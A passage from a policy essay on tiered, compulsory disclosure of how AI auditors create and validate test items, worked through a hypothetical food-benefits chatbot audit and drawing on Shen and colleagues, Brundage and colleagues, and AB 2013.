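An evaluator who withholds a dangerous dataset should still describe it. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to share how they created and validated the data, summary information, and possibly some invented examples. For tests of safeguards, it adds that the description must not let readers work out the technique. Governments and oversight bodies could see more than the public, and developers could receive detailed findings to help them fix problems.

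This is guidance, so evaluators decide what to withhold. An evaluator who depends on a developer for work has a motive to withhold too much. A law could keep the three exceptions but require the evaluator to list what it withheld and let a regulator check the reasons.

Brundage and colleagues support tiers for a different reason. They argue that public transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in frontier AI, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to examine those details and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

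The proposed public summary covers the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions. A benefits auditor could meet that standard without disclosing where any of the questions came from, and the official would have to trust that someone competent had judged them suitable. People accept this from financial auditors, who work under detailed standards and an inspector. AI auditors have neither, so for now publishing more of the provenance record would be safer.

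Tiered disclosure is compatible with a duty to disclose publicly. Brundage, Buolamwini, Stephen Casper (who co-wrote *Audit Cards*) and Daniel Ho (who co-wrote the critique described next) signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity.

### Three fallacies, applied to test items

Shen and colleagues favour transparency but doubt that current laws on AI data achieve it. They identify three fallacies, each of which overlooks a gap. The specification gap is between a law's goal and the information it requires, the enforcement gap is between duties on paper and actual compliance, and the impact gap is between disclosure and any change in behaviour. They write mainly about training data, so their argument needs some adjustment for test items.

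A law that requires a description of training data but not access to it can leave a specification gap, and descriptions of test items have similar limits. The dates, the sampling frame and the results by question type are enough for the official to tell whether the 55% score on log questions still applies in November. But to judge whether the 200 questions resemble the rest of the logs, someone has to read a random sample of both. Detecting contamination may require searching the training data, and finding out whether the auditor tried ten samples requires a run log. A law that just required disclosure of "the source of the data" would help answer only some of these questions.

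A specification gap is easier to close for test items than for training data. Full access to a large model's training data is expensive to provide, and developers consider it a valuable secret. The benefits auditor could send all 1,000 questions to a regulator in one small file.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, a common model for AI transparency rules. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

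Test items are much easier to check than training data, since an auditor with access to the originals can quickly trace a sample. The difficulty is finding someone to check them. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that an agency can overlook problems even in short documents that anyone can read. Shen and colleagues recommend naming one responsible agency, funding it properly and setting penalties in proportion to the violation, all of which a duty to disclose provenance would need.

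The impact gap is the hardest to close. Disclosure changes a company's behaviour through public pressure only if people understand the disclosure, have an alternative, and switch to it. US home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers. People who need food aid can't choose a different state agency with a better chatbot, and few of them will read an audit report.

The official, however, can switch the chatbot off, so for a public service it may be enough for one person with authority to understand the record. Shen and colleagues also recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to others, as researchers did with New York's hiring audits. But disclosure doesn't always embarrass a company into improving. The hiring-software company Landed kept using random numbers after describing the method in public.

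Companies may also respond by over-reporting, which makes disclosure less useful. After the US required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for listing sesame unnecessarily than for omitting it from the label. An AI auditor could similarly write "may be contaminated" beside every benchmark. To prevent this, a rule could require auditors to report what they checked and what they found, not just list risks.

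Other researchers have similar doubts about audits. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of New York's hiring law, which appears too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. Raji also co-wrote the recommendation for compulsory disclosure, so it is possible to support a duty to disclose without having much faith in current audits.

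### Objections to a duty

The table separates a duty to publish test items from a duty to describe how the auditor made them. The ratings are based on judgement, not measurement.

| Objection | Against publishing the items | Against describing how they were made |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could train on them | Strong | Weak, unless the description lets readers recreate the items |
| They could help someone cause harm | Strong for tests about weapons or hacking | Weak for most tests, stronger for tests of safeguards |
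| They contain personal details | Strong for questions from logs | Weak |
| They are trade secrets | Moderate, since a private test set may be an auditor's main asset | Weak for dates, sources and counts; moderate for unusual methods |
| Disclosure costs too much | Moderate, since someone must remove personal details and get permissions | Moderate for small firms |
| Standards are premature | Weak | Moderate for a rigid form, weak for basic facts |
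| The law can't compel speech | Uncertain | Uncertain, but probably weaker for plain facts |

The instructions an auditor gives a language model are a difficult case because they describe the items but also let others produce more. If the benefits auditor published its instructions and named the model, the developer could use these with the agency's manual to generate thousands of similar questions and train on those questions. The public record could instead name the model and summarise the instructions in a sentence.

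Industry groups objected to AB 2013, California's law on training data, on trade secret grounds. According to Shen and colleagues, opponents also complained of vague terms, doubted that compliance was technically feasible, and argued that disclosure would harm competition. Legislators responded by reducing the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". xAI then sued, objecting that the law does not make clear how the information would be valuable to consumers. By weakening the requirement to satisfy opponents, legislators had made the law harder to defend on that point.

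The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, raises a related concern about replication. To repeat a test, outsiders may need everything from the exact prompts to the marking rules, and some of this could reveal a company's intellectual property. But the Forum also accepts that outsiders reviewing a company's methods need documents such as test specifications, justifications and marking rules. It therefore seems to object more to giving outsiders the means to repeat a test than to describing the test to qualified reviewers. Its report covers assessments that companies arrange "where appropriate" and excludes regulatory compliance, so it does not directly oppose a legal duty to disclose.

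Compulsory disclosure could burden small firms more, because a provenance record takes up a larger share of a short audit. If the record takes two working days to write, that is 2% of a 100-day audit but 20% of a ten-day one. The EU's code of practice addresses this by letting smaller companies report in less detail. For test items, a short compulsory form would be better than an exemption, because an applicant who gets a wrong answer is no better off if the auditor was small. The form could cover only where the questions came from, their dates, how many came from each source, how they were selected, which were removed and who wrote the reference answers. The Canadian institute similarly wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

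The Frontier Model Forum points out that no technical standards exist for testing frontier models' capabilities, which makes results difficult to compare. Among supporters of disclosure, Brundage and colleagues warn against locking in immature practices, and the Canadian institute warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. These are good reasons not to fix a maximum overlap score or a compulsory filtering method. They don't justify waiting to ask when a question was written, because the answer won't depend on which evaluation method becomes standard. The lack of standards also strengthens the case for a description, since there is no usual method that readers can assume an auditor followed.

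xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. This objection could apply to any duty to disclose publicly, whether it covers the test items or only their description. US courts tend to let governments require plain facts from businesses more readily than opinions. A duty to state that 400 questions date from March 2025 would therefore probably be easier to defend than a duty to comment on a test's "biases". The agency could also avoid most of this dispute by requiring disclosure in its contract with the auditor, who would be free to turn down the work. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing rules.

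Companies may also avoid voluntary audits if they have to publish the results. An executive at one auditing firm told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that some legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. This objection applies mainly to disclosing results, because the origin of the questions reveals little about whether a company broke the law. A legislature could prevent the problem by making audits compulsory too. In the survey, 95% of respondents supported this, although 53% wanted it only for high-stakes systems.

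### Three levels for the benefits audit

The draft below sets out who would see each part of the benefits chatbot's record. Each level includes everything in the levels above it. "Auditor" covers the firm doing the audit and any other firm that later checks its work under a confidentiality agreement.

| Level | Entries | What the reader still could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Score and number of questions for each source; authors and dates; sampling frames and selection rules; removals and reasons; who wrote and checked the reference answers, and how many mistakes they found; contamination checks done and not done; number of test runs; chatbot version and test conditions; one invented example per source; who paid; a hash of the full test file; a list of what the auditor withheld and why | False entries; wrong reference answers; badly worded questions; removals with misleading reasons;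 unreported runs |
| Auditor | All 1,000 questions and reference answers; the chatbot's replies; instructions and settings for the model that wrote questions; rejected items, with personal details masked; full run logs; access to the June logs to draw a fresh sample; the developer's list of training data sources | Conversations deleted before the auditor gained access; paraphrases in training data that the auditor can't search; runs missing from the auditor's own log |
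| Regulator | The developer's server logs, to compare with the auditor's run logs; the developer's own tests of the chatbot before launch; searches of the training data; contracts and payments; the 15 log questions excluded for personal details, where the law permits | Deletions that left no other copy; tests that both parties kept out of their logs; training on paraphrases that nobody recognises |

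The public level contains nearly everything the official needed to interpret the 85%, including the breakdown by source, the random selection from the logs and the removal of 45 questions for lack of facts. None of that required publishing a real applicant's question. The auditor level is mainly for checking whether the public entries are true. The regulator level adds evidence that the developer probably wouldn't hand over voluntarily.

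Someone has to decide who qualifies for the middle level. Raji has proposed a national board that would certify auditors and set audit standards, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. California's new register of auditors could serve a similar purpose if its entry standards are meaningful. Without such a check, a developer could set up a friendly "auditor" to obtain the questions for a rival's test.

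The developer also needs some information to fix the chatbot's mistakes. Of the 150 questions that the chatbot got wrong, 90 came from logs that the developer already holds and 20 came from a public benchmark. Only the 40 written by the language model could be new to the developer. The auditor could give the developer 20 of those and keep the other 20 to check whether the fixes also work on questions the developer was not given. This check would be fair only if the developer had not stored the questions during the original test.

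The auditor could also publish many of the machine-written questions later, with their old reference answers, once the benefits rules change and those questions are useless for testing the chatbot. Outsiders could then recompute the file's hash and judge the quality of the questions. If the file also contains log questions, this works only if the auditor hashed each question separately.

### Disagreements about facts and values

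Part of the dispute is about facts that researchers could investigate, such as whether public disclosure changes what companies do. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said it is "extremely difficult" to tell whether audits improve accountability, because auditors disclose so little. Shen and colleagues take much of their evidence from food labels and home loans, which may not predict how officials or other auditors would use a provenance record. New York's hiring law gives more direct evidence, but the city enforced it too weakly to show what a well-enforced duty would achieve.

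Another open question is how much a description helps developers game a test. An evaluator with 20 private tests could publish detailed descriptions of 10, chosen at random, and see whether scores on those rise faster than scores on the other 10. A large difference would justify keeping more of the record confidential. Researchers could also measure how many auditors leave the market after disclosure becomes compulsory, and whether regulators act on the confidential reports they receive.

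Better evidence about the effects of disclosure would not fully settle whether it should be compulsory. Some people believe that applicants are entitled to know how the state tested a chatbot that may affect their food aid, and that this information should be published even if hardly any of them read it. Others value disclosure only for its effects, and would drop a duty that cost a lot and changed nothing.

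People also disagree about who should have to justify their decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would require a company to give a reason for each redaction, whereas the Frontier Model Forum lets companies decide when an outside assessment is appropriate. Brundage and colleagues are more willing than Costanza-Chock and colleagues to let experts judge confidential evidence on the public's behalf. This difference depends partly on how much one trusts experts paid by companies.

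Finally, people differ on how to weigh disclosing too much against disclosing too little. Nobody can take back a dangerous test item after publishing it, but an auditor can release a withheld one later. This supports caution about publishing items, but it only weakly supports withholding a description of the benefits questions, because the agency may have to decide about the chatbot before the auditor releases anything more.
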